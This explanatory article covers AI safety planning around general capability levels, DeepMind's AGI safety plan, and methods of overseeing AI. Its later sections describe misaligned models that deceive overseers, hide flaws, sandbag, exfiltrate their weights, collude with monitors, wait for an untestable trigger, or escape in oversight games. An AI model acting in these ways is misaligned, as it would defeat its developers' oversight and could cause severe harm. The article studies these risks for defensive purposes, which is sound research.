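# AI safety plans built around a level of general capability

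## General capability levels and risk thresholds

An AI safety plan sets out how a developer or government intends to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its authors usually write it before those systems exist, so they have to assume what the systems will be able to do. Some assume a general capability level, meaning a named degree of ability across a wide range of tasks, usually defined by comparison with people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's technical plan, uses as its reference a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Other plans aim for an AI that can do safety research itself, or name a level of ability that nobody should build an AI to reach.

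Developers also use risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a specified dangerous capability in one domain, such as cyberattack or biological weapons, that requires a developer to apply stated safeguards. Risk thresholds are easy to confuse with general capability levels because both mark a point in a range of AI abilities, and company documents call both "capability levels".

### The ladder of general capability

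Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Researchers have never agreed on which tasks or which humans to use for the comparison. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compared nine definitions, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter. It proposed replacing a single threshold with a capability ladder, an ordered series of general capability levels. Its precedent was the standard scale of driving automation, which had given regulators and engineers a common way to talk about self-driving cars.

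The scale has two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. Performance runs from Level 0 to Level 5, while generality is either narrow or general. The examples below are the authors' approximate placements from the first years of chatbots.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
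|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none at the time |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none at the time |
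| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none at the time |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none at the time |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question. A system's English prose, for example, is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, and its answers on contract law would be compared with those of people who know contract law. Level 4 is therefore a higher bar than "better than 99% of people" suggests. Level 5 is not defined by a percentile, and a general system at that level counts as artificial superintelligence. But "superintelligence" often means AI far beyond the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. A system that narrowly beat every living person would reach Level 5 without meeting that stronger definition.

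Morris and colleagues call a system narrow if it handles a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and general if it handles a "wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive tasks like learning new skills". Physical skill adds to a system's generality, but a system with no robot body can still reach the top level. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to learn new skills as essential to generality, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every use that people will find for it, and they expect this ability to help a system reach the next level sooner. Metacognitive tasks also include knowing when to ask a person for help and modelling what other people think.

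A system's overall rating is the minimum standard it reaches on most tasks. The leading language models of September 2023 could write short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but their mathematics and factual accuracy were still at the Emerging level, so "Levels of AGI" rated them Emerging AGI overall. By the same rule, an Exceptional AGI may be superhuman at some tasks and, because the standard applies only to most tasks, may fall well short of the 99th percentile at others.

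The rating measures what a system can do, whether or not anyone has released it. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert for the quality of its images, but thought it might be only Competent in practice because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best images. The higher rating is the relevant one for safety, since a determined attacker will learn to write those prompts. A separate scale rates autonomy, from AI as a tool under full human control to AI as an independent agent. More capable systems can work with greater autonomy, but the people who deploy them can still choose to give them less.

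"Exceptional AGI" and "Virtuoso AGI" both refer to Level 4, which was originally called "Virtuoso". Shah and colleagues changed the name to "Exceptional" in 2025 because they thought it described the level better, and Morris and colleagues then adopted the new name in a revision of their own paper. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to adjudicate claims about AGI, still uses "virtuoso" in its list of the levels.

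Nobody can yet use the ladder to measure a system, even though its percentiles look precise. Morris and colleagues left open which tasks make up the "wide range", what proportion of them a system must master, and whether some, such as the metacognitive ones, are compulsory. They also proposed no benchmark, or standard set of test tasks. They guessed that a system would have to master a very high percentage of the tasks, though probably not all of them, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. Their account makes it easier to deny a rating than to award one. Testers can deny a rating by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, but to award one they need a broad suite of tasks to which they keep adding new ones.

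Later work has criticized the same weaknesses. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that the link between human percentiles and levels needs further specification, and that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, which leaves those decisions to the laboratory that wrote the levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 to treating generality as a yes-or-no property; according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they proposed five degrees of it, based on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters. This matters for safety planning because two systems that both count as "general" could differ considerably in what they can do. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels with a taxonomy of human cognitive abilities and a method for evaluating systems against it, arguing that existing benchmarks miss part of human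 cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a percentage instead of levels, with a well-educated adult as the standard, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

Morris and colleagues provisionally connected their levels to risks. They expected harm from systems below Expert AGI to come mostly from what people do with them, and they expected job losses and economic disruption at Expert. They placed many of the worries about existential catastrophe at Exceptional AGI and above, where a system that outperforms its operators on a broad range of tasks might deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal. But they also warned that the order in which a system acquires its skills may matter for safety, and gave the example of strong chemical engineering arriving before strong ethical reasoning. The level alone does not record that order, and two systems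 at the same level can differ in the skills that make one of them dangerous.

### The risk threshold

Risk thresholds start from those particular skills. Morris and colleagues noticed the contrast because the AI developer Anthropic published the first version of a threshold-based policy while they were working on the ladder. They suggested that a future AGI benchmark could include tests for the dangerous capabilities in Anthropic's policy, which would link points on the ladder to specific risks and safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, now lists twelve developers with published policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Capability thresholds are one of the elements these policies share.

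A working threshold needs a domain, a capability within that domain, a test for the capability, and a safeguard that the developer must have in place once a model has that capability. For example, according to Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026), OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity tier of its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. A model at this tier needs no step-by-step human guidance to discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks. Astra had a perfect score on known vulnerabilities in a public benchmark of exploit development, and in an internal evaluation it found two previously unknown real flaws. OpenAI delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build and test stronger protections, and at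 first limited the most advanced cyber features to vetted users.

Developers can set a threshold by working backwards from the harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company studied several high-impact attacks with experts, estimated what each step cost the attackers, and considered how far foreseeable AI could reduce those costs. Because a model might cross a threshold between rounds of testing, Google DeepMind also sets an earlier alert threshold, which prompts a closer assessment and a response plan.

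Risk thresholds depend on whether a model adds enough to someone's power to do harm, not on how it compares with skilled adults. A model can cross one while remaining poor at most other things, so Astra's result under the Preparedness Framework is almost no evidence of how well it drafts contracts or teaches children to read. Conversely, the chess program Stockfish is at Level 5 for narrow systems on the scale by Morris and colleagues, yet no developer needs special safeguards for it. If a general system rose from Competent to Expert, researchers would have a common term for the change, but nobody would have to act on it, because the scale's levels carry no required safeguards.

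The duty that comes with a threshold is also limited. It rests on a policy that the developer wrote and can change, and Google DeepMind may wait until a model reaches the threshold to choose particular safeguards. Even so, the company has committed to deciding at that point whether the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model.

### Planning around a level

Developers of many technologies can release a product in stages, watch for problems and fix them. Shah and colleagues accept this approach for most AI risks but reject it for severe harm, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They leave the exact threshold to society, but it lies somewhere between a fatal self-driving car crash and the permanent destruction of humanity. Their plan focuses on two sources of severe harm. Misuse is harm that a user intends and the developer does not, as when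 a hacker gets a model's help to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment is harm that the AI system knowingly causes against the developer's intent, as when it gives a confident answer that it knows is wrong and that will survive human checking. To show that it has dealt with either, a developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

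Safeguards against severe harm must be planned before the harm happens, while the system that could cause it is still hypothetical. Planning around a level means picking one general capability level, the planning level, and working out the safeguards as though a system that capable were about to be deployed. This choice settles questions that a list of separate thresholds leaves open. For instance, whether a human reviewer can still judge the system's work depends on how its abilities compare with the reviewer's across everything it does, and the answer may be quite different at Level 2 than at Level 4.

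DeepMind's plan uses Exceptional AGI as its planning level, the reference for designing safeguards. Shah and colleagues say this choice is "for illustrative purposes". They write that no one can name a single level at which all the risks will emerge, because different severe harms depend on different capabilities. The planning level can be somewhat vague because it serves only as a working assumption.

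A planning level can also mark the point at which AI takes over safety research. Shah and colleagues attribute this aim to OpenAI, which in 2022 focused on automating alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals. Shah and colleagues would also automate such research where feasible, but to speed it up rather than as their main aim. This kind of plan requires a system that can do safety research, and a system might acquire that ability well before or well after it reached the 99th percentile on everything else. Developers would also need to be able to trust the system, which no level of capability guarantees, because a capable but misaligned system could sabotage the research.

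Finally, a level can serve as a limit that developers must not cross. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence, and defines "full" AGI as a system that can autonomously perform roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level, with efficient learning. Morris and colleagues measure autonomy on a separate scale, so a system could reach their Exceptional level without being a full AGI. Like a risk threshold, a level used as a limit imposes a duty, which makes vagueness a more serious problem. Somebody has to decide whether a system has crossed the limit, against the wishes of a developer who may have spent heavily on it, and Morris and colleagues' 2023 levels came without a test that could settle the dispute.

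## How DeepMind's plan uses the Exceptional AGI level

Shah and colleagues decide case by case which risks their plan should cover, based on whether they can foresee the capability behind each risk. They cannot decide this from the Exceptional AGI level alone, because they offer that level only as an illustration.

DeepMind's public announcement of the plan, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), does not mention the Exceptional AGI level. It defines AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. A system could meet that definition while falling well short of the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

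The full paper is a research agenda, and Shah and colleagues stress that many of the problems it covers remain unsolved. It begins with the rule for choosing risks, then sets out five assumptions about how AI will develop and four areas of risk. The second half proposes technical safeguards for two of those areas, misuse and misalignment. In *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* (Filan, 2025), Albanie, a co-author who worked mostly on the assumptions, said that one aim of the paper was to expose the approach to criticism.

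### Address now or defer

When potential harms are severe, a developer has to prepare early. Shah and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. They had to rule this out by theoretical analysis, because a test could itself have caused the disaster. But researchers who prepare early know little about the capability that will cause the problem, so they may spend years on safeguards that turn out to be infeasible, disproportionate or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues call this tension the evidence dilemma, a term they take from the first International AI Safety Report.

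DeepMind's plan allows two responses to any given risk. Researchers can address it now, by identifying the research and safeguards it needs, or defer it until there is more evidence about the relevant capability. That evidence might show that the worry was unfounded or suggest what kind of safeguard would work. The plan defers a risk when the capability behind it does not look plausible given the improvements that researchers can currently foresee.

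Shah and colleagues plan for "foreseeable" capabilities, meaning those that could arise over the next several increases in the scale of AI systems. When they argue that today's methods will keep producing progress, they look about five years ahead, to 2030, because they can still make informed estimates of computing power and data over that period. They also assume that developers will keep building AI in broadly the current way, using large amounts of computation for learning and search. Albanie told Filan that this assumption is loose. It would still hold if another design replaced the transformer, which underlies current language models, but not if someone built AI by uploading human brains. After a change that large, Shah and colleagues would have to rethink much of the plan.

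Deferring work on a risk is safe only if developers notice the risk early enough to develop a safeguard. Shah and colleagues expect that they will, provided that general capability doesn't jump sharply while compute and research effort grow gradually, and that safety research speeds up along with the rest of AI research.

What researchers can foresee changes as AI develops, so this rule can add risks to the plan even while the planning level, the 99th percentile of skilled adults, stays roughly the same. For example, a risk that was too speculative to address in April 2025 could become foreseeable a year later, and the plan would then cover it.

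### What the plan covers and what it defers

Shah and colleagues apply the rule to several examples. The table gives their decision on each and the main reason for it.

| Risk or capability | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of dangerous capabilities | Address | Early signs already exist, and the same method should work for later capabilities |
| Chatbots, reasoning models and agents | Address | The details differ, but one general approach to oversight fits all of them |
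| Superhuman concepts and abilities | Address | AI can help people oversee systems moderately stronger than themselves |
| Unintended goals that show up in new situations | Address | They can appear without any powerful new form of learning |
| AI systems that do research much as people do | Address | Sabotage of the research is a misalignment risk like any other |
| Automation that speeds up capabilities research far more than safety research | Defer | The right response depends on what future systems are good at |
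| AI systems that edit their own weights | Defer | Shah and colleagues do not expect this in the foreseeable future |
| Goal drift | Defer | Learning during use looks far too weak to cause it |
| Superintelligence | Defer | Nobody yet knows which new capabilities it would have |

Chatbots and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lie on the same spectrum, so Shah and colleagues expect similar risks from both. Agents add new risks because they can act through tools. For example, a misaligned agent with network scanning tools would find it easier to smuggle out a copy of its own weights, the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model. Controlling access to tools is therefore important for an agent but much less so for a chatbot.

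Shah and colleagues address misuse on the assumption that dangerous capabilities will appear in leading models from a few centralized developers, who can restrict access to them. But a dangerous capability might instead come from several easily reproduced components working together. If a developer put safeguards on one component, an attacker could rebuild it without them. This could happen at any general capability level, since it depends on how people build AI systems and not on how the systems compare with skilled adults.

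Some research by AI systems falls within the Exceptional AGI level, and some falls beyond it. Shah and colleagues expect AI to help with tasks that human researchers already do, such as implementing experiments and creating datasets. They expect safety and capabilities research to speed up at roughly similar rates, because both involve these tasks. If automation later sped up capabilities research more, developers might have to invest more in applying AI to safety, but the paper doesn't specify how. An AI system that directly edited its own weights would fall beyond the level, because it would no longer be improving AI by the methods that human researchers use.

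Goal drift is a change in an AI system's goals after training, while the system is in use. Language models can already learn from the text they are given without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. A system that was very good at this might revise its understanding of the world so much that the concepts behind its original goals no longer fit. Its goals could then change, and it might lose the safe behavior its developers had trained into it.

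Shah and colleagues gave several reasons for thinking goal drift was some way off. The reasoning that models did during use appeared much too weak to cause it. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had argued in 2020 that AI would probably lag far behind people for a long time at meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Current designs also give up some capacity for long step-by-step reasoning in exchange for efficient training, which suggested that goal drift might require a new architecture. Shah and colleagues still want developers to monitor progress in meta-learning, and they expect many of their techniques to extend to goal drift if it becomes plausible.

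DeepMind's plan does address a similar problem called goal misgeneralization. A system might seem to pursue the intended goal throughout training, then pursue a different one in an unfamiliar situation. The developer may have been wrong about which goal the system had learned. This doesn't require the system to learn powerful new concepts while in use, so it could happen with much less advanced systems.

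Shah and colleagues follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining superintelligence as human-like general intelligence taken to an unimaginable degree. They expect such a system to have capabilities that nobody has yet considered, which would bring new risks. They leave these risks for later, but their plan still includes oversight of a moderately superhuman system. They also expect earlier AI systems to help align their successors, so people might not have to solve the problems of superintelligence alone.

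### Exclusions that do not depend on capability

The plan also omits several risks for reasons unrelated to how capable AI becomes. Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of safeguard each one needs, which gives four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They note that these areas apply to AI in general, not just AGI.

This grouping splits more familiar categories, such as loss of control, among several risk areas. If a person deliberately helps an AI system escape control, Shah and colleagues treat that as misuse, because the safeguards resemble those against terrorists who want weapons. If the system escapes against its developer's wishes, they call it misalignment. If society gradually hands over decisions to AI until people have little influence left, they call it a structural risk. The areas can overlap, as when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person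 to help it steal its own weights.

Mistakes are harms that an AI system causes without realizing it. For instance, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they think ordinary safety engineering, which already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, will work well when there is no adversary. They do briefly suggest four precautions: making AI more capable, keeping it away from situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions automatically before they take effect, and releasing it in stages.

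Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, where no change to a single person or system would have prevented the harm. Each tends to need its own solution, often new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't create alone. Shah and colleagues leave out governance for a similar reason, though they consider it at least as important as the technical work. If one company restricts a dangerous capability and its competitors do not, an attacker can use a competitor's model.

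Because powerful AI might arrive by 2030, Shah and colleagues favour safeguards that a developer can add quickly to its existing training methods. They support longer-term work, such as mathematical proofs about software and theories of how agents behave, but the plan does not focus on it.

Albanie told Filan that the paper also does not cover the possible suffering of AI systems, which information would be dangerous for one AI system to give another, or how to handle a harm that builds up through many small contributions from systems at different companies.

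All of these problems could arise with an Exceptional AGI. The planning level specifies the kind of system Shah and colleagues have in mind, but their plan covers only part of the severe harm such a system could cause.

### Does the label fit the scope?

Choosing a different level would not have changed most of the decisions on the list, because none of the main reasons for deferring a risk refers to the 99th percentile. Shah and colleagues defer self-editing because they do not expect AI research to take that form, and they defer goal drift because current systems learn too little during use. Either reason could hold at Level 3 or Level 5.

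Shah and colleagues state a second limit alongside the level, and it explains more of the list. They focus on capabilities that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots, acquire through gradient descent. This is the standard training method, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its errors. The plan covers a superhuman concept that a model acquires in this way, but it may defer an equally powerful concept that a model forms while in use. This limit depends on how the model acquired the concept, which a comparison with skilled adults cannot show.

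The percentile is also imprecise because it depends on who counts as a skilled adult. Albanie told Filan that for juggling, he would count people who can perhaps juggle three balls. A stricter standard would make Level 4 harder to reach.

The level is more useful for thinking about oversight. Readers who picture a Level 4 system rather than an ordinary chatbot are more likely to see why Shah and colleagues want AI to help people review its work.

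The plan covers superhuman abilities, which is compatible with the Exceptional AGI label because the ladder allows a system at that level to be superhuman at some tasks. Shah and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system for predicting the structure of proteins, whose grasp of proteins they think far exceeds anyone's. They add that AI systems with merely human abilities could achieve superhuman results by working faster and in greater numbers. Someone who knew only the 99th percentile figure, however, might expect the plan to stop at the abilities of top professionals.

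One of the abilities that the plan defers is harder to reconcile with the label. In their discussion of superintelligence, Shah and colleagues say their approach does not address in-context learning strong enough to produce novel concepts, though they describe this as "a capability that humans possess". It seems odd to leave an ability that people already have for a discussion of superintelligence, and it is unclear whether a system could reach Level 4 without it.

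A system could reach the Exceptional level without being able to form new concepts. Morris and colleagues require the 99th percentile only on most tasks, and they leave open whether any particular task is compulsory. A system might outperform nearly all skilled adults at drafting contracts, diagnosing illnesses and writing software, using concepts it acquired in training, and still fail when a job called for a new one. It might also learn new skills through further training, since their definition does not require a system to learn them in context.

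Such a system would fit poorly with what Morris and colleagues meant by generality, though, because they considered the ability to learn new skills essential to it. Many skilled occupations also involve forming new concepts. The best scientists do this when existing ideas can't explain their results, and an AI system that couldn't would struggle to match them at original research. If Level 4 requires this ability, the plan defers something that its own reference system would have.

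The looser reading also fits better with what Shah and colleagues say about timing. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, but they defer dealing with goal drift partly because AI may lag behind people at meta-learning for a long time. These claims are easy to reconcile if an Exceptional AGI can be weak at meta-learning, but if it has to match the best human learners, a long lag in meta-learning would also delay Exceptional AGI.

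The choice of reading matters for safety because strong in-context learning could also cause goal drift. If an Exceptional AGI can have this ability, a developer preparing for one should at least consider that its goals might change after training. Shah and colleagues would watch for the ability and extend their techniques when it appeared. That is reasonable if there is enough warning, but reaching Level 4 would not by itself provide that warning, since a system could get there with or without the ability. It would be more accurate to say that the plan covers foundation models whose important capabilities come from training, up to a moderately superhuman level.

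### Criticism and replies

In *On Google's Safety Plan* (April 2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised DeepMind for publishing its plan and for being open about what it had deferred, but he disagreed with several of the deferrals. He suspected that Shah and colleagues were already wrong to think goal drift was not coming soon, though he gave no evidence for this. He also listed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, as deferred. That is only partly right, because the plan covers AI systems that do research the way people do.

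Mowshowitz was also concerned about the focus on the near term. He argued that even a foreseeable risk may arrive too quickly for researchers who have not started work on it. He accepted that Google need not do everything itself, but he doubted that universities had the speed or resources for the longer-term research. He thought Google was well placed to do some of it.

His best argument concerns decisions that become hard to reverse. A choice that looks beneficial today might lead to a world in which no affordable safeguard would work, and researchers can recognize such choices only if they have thought about later risks. Shah and colleagues leave a gap here in their case for deferral. They consider the effort researchers could waste by starting too early and argue that there will be time to develop safeguards later, but they say less about options that could disappear in the meantime. Developers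 could study those options without designing a full set of safeguards for superintelligence, so the evidence dilemma is a weaker reason to put off this work.

Mowshowitz also found a gap in the four risk areas. A person might rely on an AI system for more and more decisions until they lost control over their own life, without any misuse, misalignment or mistake. Structural risk is the closest fit, but Shah and colleagues define it by interactions among several people, organizations or systems. One person's dependence on one assistant doesn't fit that definition well, even if millions of people have the same experience.

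Mowshowitz was most worried by the assumption that AI capabilities will not make large jumps. He accepted planning mainly for gradual progress, but he wanted a backup plan that settled in advance who could raise the alarm and what would happen next. He cited GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as past jumps. In the discussion of *On Google's Safety Plan* on the forum LessWrong, one of the plan's authors replied that these were well within what they meant by continuous progress and that the approach should handle larger jumps. A new release can look like a leap to users even when the developer has seen steady improvement. The author admitted that they could be wrong about jumps but did not offer the backup plan Mowshowitz had asked for.

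Another commenter in that discussion found the assumption rather convenient for a company that wants to keep developing AI, and doubted that DeepMind would follow a safety plan that got in the way of that. This suspicion about motives does not show that the assumption is false, but it gives outsiders a reason to want evidence from people who do not work at the company.

Filan asked whether choosing Exceptional AGI had limited the work on misuse. The proposed safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, suppressing its dangerous knowledge and monitoring its users. All require the developer to know what is dangerous. Filan borrowed Bostrom's example of a world where anyone can make a powerful explosive by heating sand in a microwave oven. If an AI system revealed a danger like that, people might exploit it before the developer knew what to block.

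Albanie attributed the focus on known dangers to the current state of research on misuse, not to the chosen level. He expected new threats to appear as AI systems became able to absorb more information and act faster. He agreed that the safeguards depend on identifying threats, and said developers would therefore have to keep looking for new ones. On this account, the plan's coverage of misuse depends on how well the developer anticipates threats, whatever level its models have reached.

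Shah still expects developers to have warning of serious problems. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in December 2025, Shah thinks researchers can already make progress on challenges such as overseeing superhuman systems. Shah acknowledged that some risk remains when AI becomes powerful enough to take over, because methods that worked on weaker systems might fail then.

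## What the level implies for overseeing an AI system

Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, then making the highly rated kinds more common. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. If they regularly miss a certain kind of mistake, training rewards the system for making it. The system may even learn to give answers it could identify as wrong, because people approve of them.

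An Exceptional AGI would make such mistakes much harder to catch. On most tasks in its range, only about one skilled adult in a hundred could outperform it. Developers would struggle to hire enough such lawyers to rate its legal work, and they would need different experts for medicine and software, because hardly anyone is in the top 1% of several professions.

Still, people can often judge work that they could not have produced. An average chess player can confirm a checkmate that only a grandmaster would have found. Shah and colleagues compare this to the distinction in computer science between problems that are easy to solve and problems whose solutions are easy to check. So good overseers would be scarce at the 99th percentile, but human oversight would not necessarily fail.

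Shah and colleagues base that stronger conclusion on the separate assumption that nothing fundamental in current methods will stop AI at human ability. In their example, a person trying to rate a move by AlphaGo, the Go program, may have no idea whether the move is good. They expect oversight to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, especially when the system works at machine speed and scale. They therefore plan to use AI to help oversee sufficiently powerful systems. Overseers of a Level 4 system would need this help on any task where the system was superhuman, and the help would also be useful wherever there were too few experts.

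### Amplified oversight

Amplified oversight means using AI systems to help people judge outputs they could not judge alone. Shah and colleagues' standard for it is that a person's feedback on an output should be as good as if that person understood all of the system's reasons for producing it and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision.

Developers need more elaborate oversight methods as tasks get harder. If people can demonstrate a task, the system can copy them. If demonstrations are too slow or difficult, people can rate the system's own attempts. Once raters start to miss mistakes, another AI can write critiques for them. Earlier studies found that such critiques helped people catch more bugs in AI-written code. But a critique may also be wrong, and then raters need help judging it. Debate extends this idea by having two copies of an AI system point out flaws in each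 other's output to a judge. In 2025 Shah and colleagues planned to focus their oversight research mostly on debate.

One of their examples is an AI that drafts legal contracts thousands of pages long. Suppose a client wants the right to cancel if a supplier misses a delivery. Page 40 grants that right, but under a definition on page 2,100, a delivery counts as missed only after 90 days. A lawyer might need weeks to find the problem. A second copy of the AI, the critic, is rewarded for convincing the judge that the contract is flawed, and it can quote the two passages side by side. The drafting AI might reply that a clause on page 2,300 overrides the definition, and the critic might then show that this clause covers only a different supplier. The judge has to read a few short passages instead of the whole contract. If the judge sides with the critic, the drafting AI loses reward, so over many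 such debates it should learn not to hide flaws.

The method has some support from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. If both debaters play as well as possible, a judge with limited time can follow one line of argument and still reach the answer that a search through every possible argument would give. The questions such a judge can settle form the class PSPACE, which includes problems that seem far too hard for the judge to solve or check alone.

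Debate depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend. A dishonest debater could break a claim into hundreds of smaller claims, one of them false, without either side knowing which. An honest opponent could then only guess where the flaw was. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe DeepMind's partial answer, in which the opponent gives a probability for each smaller claim instead of choosing one to attack. The dishonest debater must then say which probability is unreasonable, but it can't know because of its own obfuscation.

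Debate also can't correct a judge who gets even the simplified question wrong. Human raters may prefer longer answers, or answers that match what they already believe. In a DeepMind study of fact-checking that Shah and Farquhar summarize, AI-generated evidence helped people a lot, but adding details such as the AI's reasoning and confidence could make them trust the AI too much and become less accurate. Debate may be impossible if a system acts on a statistical pattern in an enormous dataset that nobody can put into words.

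### Robust training

Even excellent oversight covers only the cases someone examines. A system could behave well in all of them and still cause harm in an unusual situation, through goal misgeneralization or because it had been waiting until nobody was testing it. Expert debates over every action would cost too much, so Shah and colleagues would give most of the work to cheaper AI judges. These would usually be weaker than the system they oversee, so they would have to recognize when they were unsure and ask for better oversight. A developer could use the previous generation of AI, which it had already aligned, to judge the next.

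With a judge in place, the developer can use adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that make the system behave badly and training it to behave well on them. But a deceptive system could wait to misbehave until it sees a signal that no tester can produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but practically impossible to find. Shah and colleagues suggest altering the model's internal activity so that it behaves as though it had seen the factors. This is promising in principle, but testers would have to avoid making the model believe that its developer wanted the bad behaviour.

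A model that stops misbehaving under a judge may have improved, or it may have learned what the judge can't detect. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend keeping some methods out of training and using them only to check the finished model. If the model turns out misaligned anyway, their second line of defence is to limit the harm it can do by treating it like an untrusted insider.

### Which safety case still works

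Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of safety case for misalignment. The simplest is an inability argument, which is that the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. In April 2025 they thought this argument was appropriate for the models of the time but might soon stop applying.

Developers can argue separately for each danger that a model is unable to cause severe harm. If a skilled attacker can't cause severe harm by hacking with a model's help, the model probably can't do so by itself. OpenAI could hardly make this argument about Astra after rating it Critical for cybersecurity. Astra could still be unable to cause severe harm in other ways, so inability arguments may stop holding at different times for different dangers.

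A broader version of the argument is that, to carry out almost any harmful plan undetected, a misaligned system would have to understand its situation, see why hiding its goals was useful, and act subtly enough to avoid notice. If it lacked these abilities, a developer would not need to test every route to harm. But models will probably acquire them before they become capable of causing severe harm, so the broad argument is likely to fail while some of the narrower ones still hold. A misaligned model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An Exceptional AGI would probably have most of the abilities needed to avoid detection, although the level's definition does not guarantee any particular one.

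Once a system could cause harm, the developer would need a supervision argument, meaning a case that someone would notice a harmful output and stop it in time. This is hard to make when the system's work is beyond the overseer's ability to judge. AI monitors can help, but the argument fails if a monitor is misaligned and colludes with the system it watches.

An incentives argument is that training rewarded the intended goal, so the system should be pursuing it. Better oversight strengthens this argument but does not rule out goal misgeneralization. An understanding argument avoids this problem because it is based on knowing how the finished model works, in enough detail to show that all its outputs will be safe. Shah and colleagues say researchers are far from knowing this much. They also expect inability and supervision arguments, the most developed kinds, to be insufficient for highly capable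 systems, so the planning level requires evidence that nobody yet knows how to produce.

### Measuring the gap

A percentile gives no indication of how often a weaker overseer would catch a stronger system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate this by treating oversight as a game. A stronger AI tries to get past a weaker one, and each side has an Elo rating, the measure of skill that chess players use. The overseer's chance of winning is:

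P = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is the stronger side's rating in that game minus the overseer's. If D is 400, the overseer's chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. It is about 24% if D is 200 and about 1% if D is 800.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability separately, using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. In their model, general ability makes no difference when a player is too weak to play the game properly. Above that point, skill rises steadily with general ability until the player can't improve any further. The steeper the rise, the more a gap in general ability matters. If each point of general ability added only half a point of skill, and the game favoured neither side, a 400-point gap in general ability would become a 200-point gap in skill at the game.

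They also considered overseeing a much stronger system in stages. A trusted AI checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, much as DeepMind would use one generation of AI to judge another. Every stage has to succeed. If skill rises point for point with general ability, extra stages help only when the game already favours the overseer. In a game that favours neither side, splitting a 400-point gap into two equal stages gives the overseer a 24% chance at each, or about 6% overall, compared with 9% for a single stage. If the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, splitting the same gap raises its chance from 50% to about 58%.

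Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, then used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general capability with the best number of stages.

| Game | What the stronger side tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid detection by a group of villagers while eliminating them one by one | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge to choose its side of a question | 51.7% |
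| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful flaw in a working program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge who chose at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability while debaters became no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped the attackers more than the overseers because stronger models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better.

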